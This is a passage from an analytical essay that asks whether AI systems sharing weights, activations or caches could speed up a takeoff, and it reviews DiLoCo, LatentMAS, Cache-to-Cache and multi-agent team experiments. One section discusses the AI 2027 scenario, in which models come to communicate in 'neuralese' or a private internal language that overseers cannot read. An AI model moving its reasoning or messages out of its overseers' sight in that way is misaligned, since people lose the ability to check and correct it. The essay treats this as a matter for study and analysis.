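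Premise 3 is a problem here too. When Qwen3-8B used notations invented by the smaller Qwen3-4B, its GPQA score fell from 47.7 to 42.1 percent. The paper attributes the drop to mismatched dialects, although notations from Qwen3-8B worked well in some larger models.

Nearly all of the remaining tokens must be there to help the model work out the answer. Pei and colleagues prove that a solution needs at least as many tokens as the information in the answer divided by the most information one token can reveal about it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is about 10 bits, and a token can carry about 17. By that formula a single token might be enough, but the model still wrote 2,361. The invented notations are therefore mainly a more efficient way to reason, which supports the earlier defence of premise 2. This also means that a faster connection between models would hardly affect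 them.

Developers can also train agents to write short messages. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) compares these messages to expert jargon. It describes a method called Optima, which rewards agents for doing the task, using few tokens and staying readable. Here too, the reward has to include a penalty for length.

### Why did the codes stop growing?

No code in these experiments kept growing richer while its task stayed the same. Often this wasn't possible, because the researchers had fixed the alphabet or the list of names. The notations in Pei and colleagues' study are a fairer test, since the model could use any symbols and rules. They improved for a few generations and then levelled off, and later rounds mostly refined what was already there. Starting with 200 notations instead of 10 raised the MATH-500 score only from 85.4 to 86.6 percent.

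This isn't surprising, because an agent that can already do its task gains nothing from a richer language. The photograph game suggests that harder tasks lead to better codes, so growth might continue if each new code let the agents take on problems that needed a richer one. That would be premise 5, but people chose the tasks in all of these studies.

The experiments also never varied how long messages took to arrive. A proper test would let agents move on to harder problems as they improved, run the same group with fast and slow messages, and measure the time between useful new symbols. If the gaps kept shrinking only when messages were fast, premises 2 and 5 would look much stronger.

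## Copies of a model that share what they learn through weights

The agents in those experiments could share what they knew only through symbols. Copies of the same neural network can instead exchange weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, thinks this gives digital minds a huge advantage over ours.

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) argues that digital models can share what they learn faster than brains or brain-like analog machines can. A digital model runs in exactly the same way on many different computers, so thousands of copies can each study a different dataset and then average the changes to their weights. What a brain-like machine learns depends on the quirks of its own hardware, so another machine can acquire that knowledge only by imitating what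 the first one does, which is slow. Hinton believes weight sharing is why chatbots have learned thousands of times more than any one person.

Hinton illustrated weight sharing with university students in a January 2026 lecture, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). A thousand people arrive at a university that offers a thousand courses, and each takes a different one. If they could share weights as they learned, after a few years they would all know the content of every course.

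### Averaging the lessons of two copies

A network learns by reducing its errors. For each weight, it calculates how much the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. The full list of these numbers is called the gradient, and training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. Two copies can pool their learning like this:

1. Both start with the same weights.
2. Each reads different data and calculates its own gradient.
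3. They exchange gradients and average them, weight by weight.
4. Both make the same averaged change, so they are identical again.

For example, a model with a single weight, *w*, might predict *w* times its input. Two copies start at *w* = 1. Copy A gets the input 1, for which the right answer is 3, and copy B gets the input 2, for which the right answer is 4. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and answer, the gradient is the prediction minus the answer, times the input, which is −2 for A and −4 for B. The copies average these to get −3, and with a step size of 0.1, both raise *w* to 1.3.

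A single model that read both examples together would have made exactly the same change. Copies that pool after every step therefore learn what one model could have learned from all the data, but in less time.

Developers already train models by pooling what many copies learn. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers trained 64 copies at once, each spread over 64 chips. Pooled learning has therefore contributed to AI progress for years, and it can't add a new burst of growth unless it becomes much more effective.

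### Ten billion times faster than talking?

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A link running at 400 gigabits per second could send them all in 40 seconds, while human speech, at 39 bits per second, would take about 13,000 years.

That makes the link about ten billion times faster. Hinton's own estimates of the advantage range from millions of times, in the abstract of his 2025 talk (the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*), to billions, in the summary of his 2026 lecture. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he assumes a trillion connections and an exchange of around a trillion bits, or one bit per connection instead of 16.

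Nearly all of this advantage comes from bandwidth. A delay of 200 milliseconds would add only half a percent to a 40-second transfer.

The comparison also exaggerates the gap because it counts the bits sent rather than the amount learned. Hinton estimates that a sentence contains roughly 100 bits. If a copy studied one sentence and then sent out all its weights, it would send 160 billion bits for every bit in the sentence.

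*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives enough detail for a more realistic example. Each copy of a model with 150 million weights trained on about 262 million tokens of text between exchanges. The model's perplexity was around 15, meaning it was as unsure of each token as if choosing among 15 equally likely ones. At that perplexity, the model could be used to compress the text to about 3.9 bits per token, or about a billion bits in total. The weights, at 16 bits each, take up 2.4 billion bits, so sending the compressed text would have used less than half as much bandwidth as sending the weights.

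Sharing weights is still useful because the other copies don't have to study the text, which is the main difference from human teaching. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton on how long and painful it is to teach someone quantum mechanics. But 200 hours of lectures at 39 bits per second contain only 28 million bits, which the 400-gigabit link could carry in 70 microseconds. Students take much longer because they have to understand the lectures, and a faster channel wouldn't speed that up.

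Hinton also says that whenever one copy learns something, all the others know it. This is too strong if the copies average their changes. Suppose only one of 10,000 copies is trained on text containing a rare fact. The average then includes one ten-thousandth of the change that copy computed. Taking bigger steps could make up for this, but it can also make training unstable.

### The receiver has to be a copy

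A shared weight has meaning only through its position in the network. The receiver therefore needs the same architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts), though a matching architecture alone isn't enough.

Suppose two small networks each have two internal units. In the first network, unit 1 responds to wheels and unit 2 responds to fur. In the second, these roles are reversed. Both networks work, but averaging them position by position produces two units that each respond half to wheels and half to fur, so the averaged network can no longer tell a bus from a cat.

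Copies avoid this problem when their weights start out the same and don't drift too far apart. Douillard and colleagues gave every copy the same starting model. The copies had to share this model, but it didn't need to be pretrained, since starting from random weights made the final perplexity only about 0.1 worse.

This is premise 3 in its strictest form. A Victorian merchant could buy the same code book as his partner, but a model can share weights only with a closely related model. Two companies normally couldn't average their models' weights even if they agreed to. A machine that redesigned its own architecture would also lose the ability to pool weights with its older copies, which would complicate a takeoff in which machines keep improving their own design.

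Unrelated models can use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Hinton points out that the teacher can supply a probability for each of, say, 32,000 possible next tokens, not just the right answer. Even the tiny probabilities are informative, because they can show, for example, that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot. But the student still has to train on the teacher's outputs.

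### How long can copies work alone?

If copies learned much more by exchanging updates constantly, that would be good evidence for the takeoff argument. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something close to this because they wanted to train models across distant groups of machines with poor connections.

In the DiLoCo method, each copy trains alone for several hundred steps. The copies then average the changes to their weights. A second procedure applies this average, along with momentum from earlier rounds, and every copy resumes training from the result.

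Working alone does change the outcome. If copies A and B from the earlier example each take two steps before averaging, they reach 1.38 and 1.64, which average to 1.51. If they exchange after each step, they reach 1.525. The results differ because copies working alone each take their second step without what the other learned in its first.

The main experiment used eight copies, each with a different kind of web text. After 24,000 steps of shared training, they trained for another 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500. Lower perplexity is better:

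| Method | Exchanges | Training time | Data and computation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0 | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight copies, exchange at every step | 64,000 | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight copies | 128 | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 0 | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than constant exchange while communicating 500 times less. Part of its lead may be due to tuning. Douillard and colleagues adjusted the settings of DiLoCo's second procedure but not the ordinary training settings, and the best values for those often change when each step uses more data.

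A single copy working alone got the best result. It used as much data and computation as the eight copies together but took eight times as long. Pooling therefore saved time in this experiment but gave a slightly worse result.

Comparisons within DiLoCo avoid the tuning problem. When the copies exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, their perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher. Increasing the number of copies from 8 to 64 also helped little, lowering perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96, although the larger group used eight times as much data and computation.

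These were small models, the largest with 400 million weights, but later work suggests that the method also works at larger sizes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo scales predictably with model size and can match or beat constant exchange for the same amount of computation. The paper also reports that the averaged updates lose some quality, and it describes an attempt to reduce that loss.

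Other successors are designed to remove the remaining waiting time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies stay slightly different after each round instead of making them identical. Its models learned about as well as DiLoCo's or slightly less well, while the machines spent more of their time computing. *LACCO* (2026) sends one round's updates while the copies work on the next.

A late update can do harm because the model's weights may have changed since it was computed. In the one-weight example, copy B's gradient was −4 when *w* was 1. If that gradient arrived after *w* had reached 1.5, where the correct value is −2, it would move *w* twice as far as it should. Some earlier methods apply late updates and then correct for them, whereas *LACCO* schedules the work so that it never applies an update from an earlier round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026)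 says that developers can combine DiLoCo with methods that shrink each update, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely.

If a training step takes 10 seconds and an exchange between two sites takes 40 seconds, copies that exchange after every step spend 80 percent of their time waiting, but only 0.8 percent if they exchange every 500 steps. At that lower rate, removing a 200-millisecond delay from each exchange would save about 0.004 percent of the total time. Copies of a model that learn together are probably the best-connected learners we know of, and they seem to lose very little when they communicate rarely.

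### When delay limits a training run

Copies can wait for each other, but the chips that run a single copy have to communicate constantly. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split each layer's calculations across several chips, which must combine their results before the next layer can begin. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 when the resulting delays would limit training.

Each training step runs forwards through all the layers and then backwards. Epoch AI assumes two exchanges per layer in each direction, so a model with 120 layers needs 480 exchanges. At 9 microseconds per exchange, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, no matter how many chips the developer uses.

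Bigger models also need more steps. By a common rule of thumb, a model with *N* weights should train on 20*N* tokens. If each step uses *B* tokens, training takes 20*N*/*B* steps. They fit into the available time *t* only if

*N* ≤ *tB* / (80*Ld*)

where *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the delay per exchange. With 4 million tokens per step and three months of training, the limit is about 400 trillion weights. Training such a model would take 2 × 10^31 operations, which Epoch AI calls the "latency wall". The largest known training run at the time used about 5 × 10^25, or 400,000 times fewer, and Epoch AI considered latency negligible for the runs of that period.

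Other delays in moving data would make training inefficient much earlier, from about 2 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach that point in around three years, but its figures imply about four, since the runs had to grow 400-fold and were growing four- or fivefold a year. It also cites a study by Zhang and others, published days before its paper, which suggested that models can learn from more tokens per step than Epoch AI had assumed. That would raise the threshold to about 3 × 10^30 operations.

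Cutting latency to a tenth would allow runs a hundred times larger, because the largest possible *N* is inversely proportional to latency and the computation grows with the square of *N*. But Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of the hardware, and it considered using more tokens per step a more likely way past the wall.

Three months is far too long for a hard takeoff, and latency limits shorter runs to much less computation. On the same assumptions, a one-day run could use at most about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. A one-hour run could use about 4 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the largest known run in 2024. So if a hard takeoff needed machines to train a large new model from scratch every hour, latency would be a serious obstacle even with unlimited chips. Machines might avoid this by making small changes to existing models instead.

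This is probably the argument's best reason to care about latency, but it supports only a modest conclusion. Lower latency would let developers finish a given training run sooner, or fit a larger one into the same time, and larger runs usually produce more capable models. Neither Epoch AI's analysis nor the DiLoCo experiments suggest that a model would learn more from the same training steps if its messages arrived sooner.

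### Would the copies become one mind?

Some people in online discussions of AI extend Vinge's idea about bandwidth and the self. They argue that machines left alone would tend to merge into a single mind, because they can exchange so much information and copy it so accurately.

In one sense, copies of a model merge in every large training run. Falcon's 64 copies, for example, ended up as one set of weights. But two copies of a finished chatbot also have identical weights, and neither has access to the other's conversation. To work as one mind, they would also have to exchange text or their internal states while they ran. Models from different families couldn't merge by averaging their weights.

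The same discussions contain an argument against runaway growth. Pooling everything that many learners know might be a huge advance over learners whose knowledge is lost when they die, but they can't repeat that gain once everything is pooled. Critics reply that machines may also gain a lot from larger networks or better designs, though those gains wouldn't come from communication.

Merging also has a drawback, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five solvers each answer 70 percent of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 70 percent of the time. Averaging gradients helps cancel errors that come from one copy's unusual data, but it preserves shared errors. The copies can produce some variety by choosing words at random or starting from different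 instructions, but it is doubtful that this would replace the separate lines of work that helped Derex and Boyd's students.

A more basic objection to the takeoff argument is that sharing weights creates no new symbols. The DiLoCo models started and finished training with the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They probably learned new concepts during training. Hinton describes how even his tiny language model of 1985 learned to turn words into patterns of features that capture their meaning, and averaging weights can spread such patterns to every copy. But the patterns don't have names, so the copies can't pass them on to a person or an unrelated model without first putting them into words.

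Hinton's argument is therefore mostly an alternative to premise 2. Machines that can directly pool what they learn have less reason to invent compressed concepts, much as Griffiths expected. They would still have a reason to use symbols for small pieces of knowledge, because a 2,000-bit definition is eight billion times smaller than a full set of a trillion weights, and any model that knows the language can read it.

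## Language models that exchange internal states instead of text

Copies of a model can share what they learn in training by sharing weights. Once models are running, they normally communicate by writing text, even if they are copies in the same building. Since 2023, researchers have tried letting models pass on their internal states, the numbers a network computes before it produces text. This is probably the closest that existing systems come to exchanging compressed concepts, although the models may be skipping the compression, as Lawrence feared.

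### What happens before a model picks a word

A language model produces each token roughly like this:

1. It looks up a list of numbers, known as an embedding, for every token it has read.
2. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the numbers and lets each position draw on earlier positions.
3. The last layer gives a list of, say, 4,096 numbers for the final position.
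4. From this list, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
5. It picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations. For every token, each layer also saves some numbers in a store called the key-value cache, so the model can use earlier text without processing it again.

Step 5 discards a lot of information. If the model gives "Greece" a probability of 60 percent and "Turkey" 40 percent, someone who reads "Greece" can't tell how close the choice was. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, cite evidence that other information is lost too. About halfway through the layers, a model's numbers for a person or place include extra facts about that person or place. The later layers keep only some of this information as they predict the next word.

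### Is a bigger message a richer one?

One token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens can carry at most log₂ *V* bits (*Beyond tokens*, a 2026 survey), which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000. An internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many.

As with Hinton's comparison for weights, this ratio counts the bits sent and not what the receiver learns from them.

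The model also computes its state entirely from its weights and the text it has read. A 500-token text contains at most 8,500 bits, about an eighth as many as the state. A copy of the model that read the same text would compute the same state, so sending the state instead of the text can save the copy some computation but can't give it any more information. A model with different weights could get more information from the state, because the state also reflects what the sender learned in training, but that model might not be able to read it.

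### Passing on an activation

Pham and colleagues introduced an early method, CIPHER, in 2023, according to Ramesh and Li. The sender averages the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one token. In the example above, it would send a mix of 60 percent "Greece" and 40 percent "Turkey". Both models need the same vocabulary and embeddings. CIPHER saves no computation, because the sender must produce as many averages as it would have produced tokens.

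Ramesh and Li's own method takes numbers from deeper inside the model:

1. Model A reads its prompt but stops after the 26th layer.
2. Model B reads a different prompt up to the same layer.
3. A's numbers for its last token replace B's numbers for its last token.
4. B continues through its remaining layers and writes the answer.

This works without any training. In one test, A read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and B had to say which country Alice was in. With two copies of the same Llama model and 100 prompts, B's accuracy was:

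| What B received from A | 3-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% |
| A written message | 69% | 77% |
| One activation | 78% | 83% |
| A's whole prompt | 84% | 86% |

Sending the activation worked better than sending the message A wrote, but forwarding A's one-sentence prompt worked best. The size calculation suggests this result for two copies of one model.

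Ramesh and Li then gave both models the same questions, with the smaller Llama model as A and the larger as B. Across seven sets of 100 questions, passing an activation scored higher than a two-round written debate on five sets and the same on one. It scored lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 64 percent against the debate's 75. Passing an activation used less than a quarter of the debate's computation.

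Some of the scores are suspiciously low, though. Five of the sets were multiple choice with four options, so random guessing should score about 25 percent, but the smaller model alone scored 11 percent in biology and 0 in law. Many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. If so, some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than shared knowledge.

### Merging two caches

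In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), one language model shares its key-value cache with another, the receiver, instead of a single activation. Both models read the same question. A third network, the fuser, uses the two caches to calculate a correction to the receiver's cache. A switch for each layer turns the correction on or off, and the receiver then writes its answer from the merged cache. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 examples and left both language models unchanged.

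They tested many pairs of models. The most informative results are for two small Qwen models, averaged here over four multiple-choice tests:

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after training on the same examples | 41.5% |
| Receiver reads a message from the other model | 42.6% |
| Receiver merges caches with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver merges caches with the other model | 48.0% |

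Merging the receiver's cache with the other model's raised accuracy by 11 points over the receiver alone. But merging it with the cache of a copy of the receiver, given the same question, raised accuracy by 9.5 points without adding any new information. So most of the gain seems to come from the fuser's training and the extra computation, and only 1.5 points from information in the other model. The comparison with text also isn't quite fair, since the models that exchanged text weren't trained to do so. The fuser had 478 million weights, nearly as many as the models it connected.

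The gain in speed is more convincing. On one test, the text method took 1,596 milliseconds per question, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing its message. The cache method took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser.

Low latency matters more when models exchange caches instead of text, which changes the earlier comparison between slow models and fast networks. If the two models were on opposite sides of the world, a 200-millisecond delay would make up 11 percent of the total time with text but 31 percent with caches. Within one data centre, the delay would still be negligible.

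Bandwidth matters much more. For each token, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, stores 73,728 numbers (about 1.2 million bits) in its cache. The cache for a 1,000-token document would take more than a second to cross a gigabit line, while the document itself would take 17 microseconds. Over a slow connection, sending the document and letting the receiver read it would often be quicker.

### A team that thinks in vectors

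LatentMAS, which Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, removes writing from nearly the whole process. In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of picking a token, it takes the final list of numbers, multiplies it by a fixed matrix so that it resembles an embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input.
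3. It repeats this for a set number of steps, often 40 to 80, and passes its whole cache to the critic.
4. The critic and the refiner do the same, and the solver writes the answer in words.

LatentMAS requires no extra training. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 81.1 percent alone, 92.3 percent in a team that exchanged text and 93.8 percent in a team that used LatentMAS. The LatentMAS run took 543 seconds, compared with 1,739 for the text run. Across all tests, Zou and colleagues report average gains over text of 2.8 or 4.6 percent, depending on how they arranged the team, and about four times the speed. Some of the differences are tiny, such as a rise from 53.3 to 56.7 percent on a maths competition with 30 problems, which is one more correct answer.

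They also calculate that a step of this kind could be 377 times as efficient as a token for Qwen3-8B. That figure is a tenth of the raw ratio and corresponds to about 1.6 usable bits per number instead of 16. The measured speed-up is about a hundredth of the calculated figure.

### What happened when others checked

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, reran LatentMAS with better controls. A team differs from a single model in more than its messages, because the last agent also sees the instructions given to the others. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a team whose last agent saw those instructions but no messages. They also replaced the internal states with blank vectors made of zeros. Average accuracy over seven tests was:

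| Setup | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Team, instructions only | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Team with written messages | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| Team with internal states (LatentMAS) | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| Team with blank vectors | 78.9% | 82.6% |

Blank vectors worked better than the agents' actual states, and written messages worked best.

The fixed matrix caused most of the loss of accuracy in the larger model, Qwen3-8B. It is meant to convert the model's output into usable input, but Qwen3-8B uses unrelated sets of numbers for input and output, and the matrix converts poorly between them. Without the matrix, accuracy recovered to 81.5 percent, about the same as with no messages. Qwen3-4B uses one set of numbers for both, but its accuracy still fell from 79.5 percent with one step to 64.3 percent with 80 steps.

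The two studies also disagree about how well a single model performs. On medical questions, Zou and colleagues measured 53.0 percent for Qwen3-8B alone, while Yang and colleagues measured 75.3 percent, the same score the earlier study reported for the whole LatentMAS team. The settings must have differed, and the improvement the earlier study found over a single model may partly reflect a weak baseline. However, Yang and colleagues ran their main comparisons only once and didn't test methods that train the models to communicate.

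Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS by giving the receiver a message that the sender had produced for a different question. On 60 competition maths problems, correct messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15.0 points, but messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3. With Qwen3-8B and 40 problems, the gains were 10.0 and 8.1 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the benefit therefore didn't come from the content of the message. On GSM8K, the wrong messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.2 points, and the correct content recovered 5.2 of those points. These samples are small, but they show that a higher score doesn't prove that information passed from one model to another.

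Newer methods may work better. *J-Comm* (2026) tested its own method and older ones under the same conditions. On problems from the AIME maths competition, two Qwen3-8B agents scored 75.0 percent with the new method, 61.7 percent with CIPHER and 51.7 percent with LatentMAS. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) makes a fairer comparison with text by training teams that exchange caches and teams that exchange written messages on the same data. It reports that learning to communicate through caches helped more than ordinary training with written messages. The failures of LatentMAS therefore seem to affect mainly models that have not learned how to exchange states.

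### Who can read whose states?

Premise 3, that receivers share enough vocabulary, is much harder to satisfy with internal states than with words. Two models that use English can exchange messages even if they are built differently. LatentMAS puts one agent's cache directly into the matching layers of the next, so its agents need matching models. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) connects models of different sizes without a translator, but their caches must have the same dimensions, and the paper tests only Qwen3 models that share a vocabulary.

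Ramesh and Li got mixed results across model families without a translator. When a Gemma model received an activation from a Qwen model, its GSM8K score rose from 45 to 55 percent, but its score for writing accurate biographies fell from 83 to 73 percent.

Other methods train a translator. Cache-to-Cache needs one for each sender and receiver, so *n* types of model that all talk to one another need *n*(*n* − 1) translators. *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) proposes a shared format instead. Each model gets one adapter to convert its cache into the format and another to convert it back, which makes 2*n*:

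| Types of model | Translators for every pair | Adapters for a shared format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

If each pairwise translator were as large as Fu and colleagues' fuser, the 9,900 translators would contain 4.7 trillion weights in total. The shared format solves most of this problem if it can represent all the information the models need to exchange.

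*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) points out another limitation of Cache-to-Cache. Both models must process the same content so that their tokens can be matched up. The method therefore doesn't suit telling a model about something it hasn't read, which is usually the reason for sending a message. The paper presents a different translator, trained for models that hold different information.

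New designs make translation even harder. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes some recent models that store a single compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, and others with layers that keep no record of individual tokens. The paper develops translators for such models, so these differences don't necessarily prevent translation. But machines that redesigned themselves might need new translators each time, and would also lose the ability to pool weights with their older copies. They could keep using text until the new translators were ready.

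### Do models already share a hidden language?

Translation would be easier if different models organised their knowledge in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow more capable, an idea they called the "Platonic representation hypothesis".

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) gives evidence for some of this. It studies text encoders, which summarise a whole passage as one list of numbers. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's lists into another's without examples of the same passage in both forms. In one test, the translated list was closest to the correct passage 99 percent of the time. Without translation, the correct passage ranked about 4,200th by closeness on average.

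However, such an encoder summarizes a finished passage, while a language model's states change with every token. The similarity between language models also has limits. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that they arrange sentences very similarly overall but agree less on which ones are close neighbours. Two models might both place cooking far from law but differ on which recipes are most alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds the reverse between language models and models that process images or video. After correcting for network size, their agreement on the overall arrangement drops, but their agreement on close neighbours remains.

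The disagreement among language models about close neighbours could matter for new concepts, which often differ only slightly from existing ones. Models probably resemble each other partly because they learn from similar human text. But a concept that one machine had just invented wouldn't be in the other's training data, so a translator trained on familiar text might turn it into the nearest familiar idea. None of these studies tests whether translation preserves a new concept.

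### Can a state become a symbol?

Most of these systems don't create symbols. A symbol has to keep its meaning from one use to the next, but a model computes a new state for each question and discards it afterwards.

In *LatComm* (2026), one model compresses a text into a packet of fixed size, and another reads the same packet whenever it answers a question about that text. The second model can be smaller and come from a different family. On questions about long articles, it answered three times as fast from packets as from the text. This comes closer to exchanging compressed concepts, because each packet stands for a longer description and can be reused. The work of making it is spread over many uses, as in the break-even rule for coining symbols. But the packets don't build on one another, so they add no layers of definition. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions, with receiving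 models of about a billion weights.

### Do the gains compound?

The best evidence on repeated exchange comes from Zou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems*. They connect a planner, a critic and a solver from different model families with small trained links. The solver's internal states go back to the planner, and the team goes round again before the solver finally writes an answer. They compare this with a team that goes round in the same way but exchanges text. Averaged over the 12 results they report for each number of rounds, accuracy was:

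| Rounds | Text | Internal states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 49.7% | 56.9% |

Exchanging states improved accuracy here, and more rounds improved it further, whereas extra rounds of text slightly lowered it. The second round of exchanging states added 1.7 points, while the third added only 1.0 and increased running time by more than the second did. Premise 5 holds only if later rounds bring larger gains or take less time.

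Accuracy is an imperfect measure of this, because the questions still unsolved after two rounds are probably the hardest. More importantly, the team starts each question with the same links and models and keeps nothing from earlier questions, so a good idea in one exchange can't speed up the next. A proper test, like the one still missing for invented codes, would have to let the agents store what they work out and use it on later problems.

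### What words are good for

Putting a thought into words takes a model time, but it might also help the model reason, most likely because words remove small errors. When a model picks the token "Greece", it feeds the same embedding back in whether its internal state matched that token perfectly or was slightly off. Tokens are separate, like the code words that telegraph companies made different enough from each other to survive mistakes. If the model passes on a vector instead, a small error can carry over into the next step and grow.

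Some of Yang and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They trained a simple classifier to identify the branch of science a question came from, using only the planner's internal states. With Qwen3-8B, when the planner was writing text, the classifier's score rose from 43.7 out of 100 using only the first state to 62.1 using 20 states. When the planner was thinking in vectors, the score fell from 47.1 to 22.6 with the additional states. Writing text seems to have kept the planner on the subject.

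But words are not always better. In the repeated-exchange experiment, the text team did not improve, and the team with trained links did not get worse. *Learning to Communicate* describes its results as a balance between combining more information and accumulating noise. Training may teach models to control the noise that words would otherwise remove, at least over a few rounds.

Words also let other people and other models check the reasoning. Ramesh and Li acknowledge that their method gives up some of this ability to check, and Yang and colleagues warn that errors can spread between agents without leaving a written record.

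### The forecast in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, predicts that by about spring 2027 a leading company's models will reason in vectors, or long lists of numbers, called "neuralese", instead of relying only on written notes. It estimates that neuralese could pass along more than 1,000 times as much information as text. If models don't adopt neuralese, the scenario suggests, they might learn to think in an efficient artificial language that people find hard to read.

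The forecast's date hasn't arrived yet, and the experiments since then give it mixed support. Trained models can gain from exchanging vectors, but the published tests mostly use small open models and can't show what the largest companies are doing. The figure of 1,000 compares raw size, and no study described here finds anything like a thousandfold gain in speed or ability.

Later in the scenario, a new model develops an internal language that its predecessor can't understand. That would make the new model harder for people to supervise, but it would also slow the spread of its concepts, because the older machines could use them only after someone built a translator or the new model explained them in words.

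## Teams and populations of language-model agents

Most language models that work together still exchange plain text. They work as agents, meaning they use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, step by step, until they finish a task. Teams of agents already message each other at machine speed, and one population numbers in the millions, so we can check whether more exchange has made them more capable.

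### When does a team beat one agent?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the most careful comparisons. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in four kinds of team, which made 260 combinations. The instructions, tools and reasoning budget stayed the same, so a team couldn't win just by thinking more. The average success rates were:

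| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

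The average change across all tasks and teams was a negligible −0.3 percent. The small differences for command-line tasks and software could easily be due to chance, since each setup was tested on only 20 problems.

The financial questions suited teams because each one could be split into parts. One agent could read the news about a company while a second read its official filings and a third worked out the effect on the company's business. A lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and had too little room to examine anything in depth.

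In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. The teams invented separate jobs, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and then used up their token budget telling each other about them. Faster messages wouldn't have helped, because a message uses the same number of tokens however quickly it arrives.

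### Did talking help?

Kim and colleagues' four kinds of team differed in who could talk to whom, so they also show what the messages themselves contributed. Averaged over the six tasks, the results were:

| Setup | Who exchanges messages | Success | Turns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nobody | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent team | Nobody | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Debating team | Everybody | 47.7% | 26.1 |
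| Team with a lead | The lead and each member | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid team | The lead and each member, plus some members with each other | 45.2% | 44.3 |

Teams that talked did much better than teams that didn't. But the teams that didn't talk are a weak comparison, because the program joined their members' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. None of the talking teams clearly beat a single agent, which needed about a quarter as many turns as the debaters. The messages also seem not to have counted toward the reasoning budget, which was equal for teams and single agents, since hybrid teams got only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens as one agent did.

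Kim and colleagues report that success levels off at around 0.39 messages per turn, which would be a useful result for the takeoff argument, but the evidence for it is thin. Only three kinds of team exchanged messages at all. The formula they fitted is

success = 0.73 + 0.28 ln *c*

where *c* is the number of messages per turn. For the hybrid teams, with *c* = 0.24, it gives a success rate of 33 percent, but they actually achieved 45.

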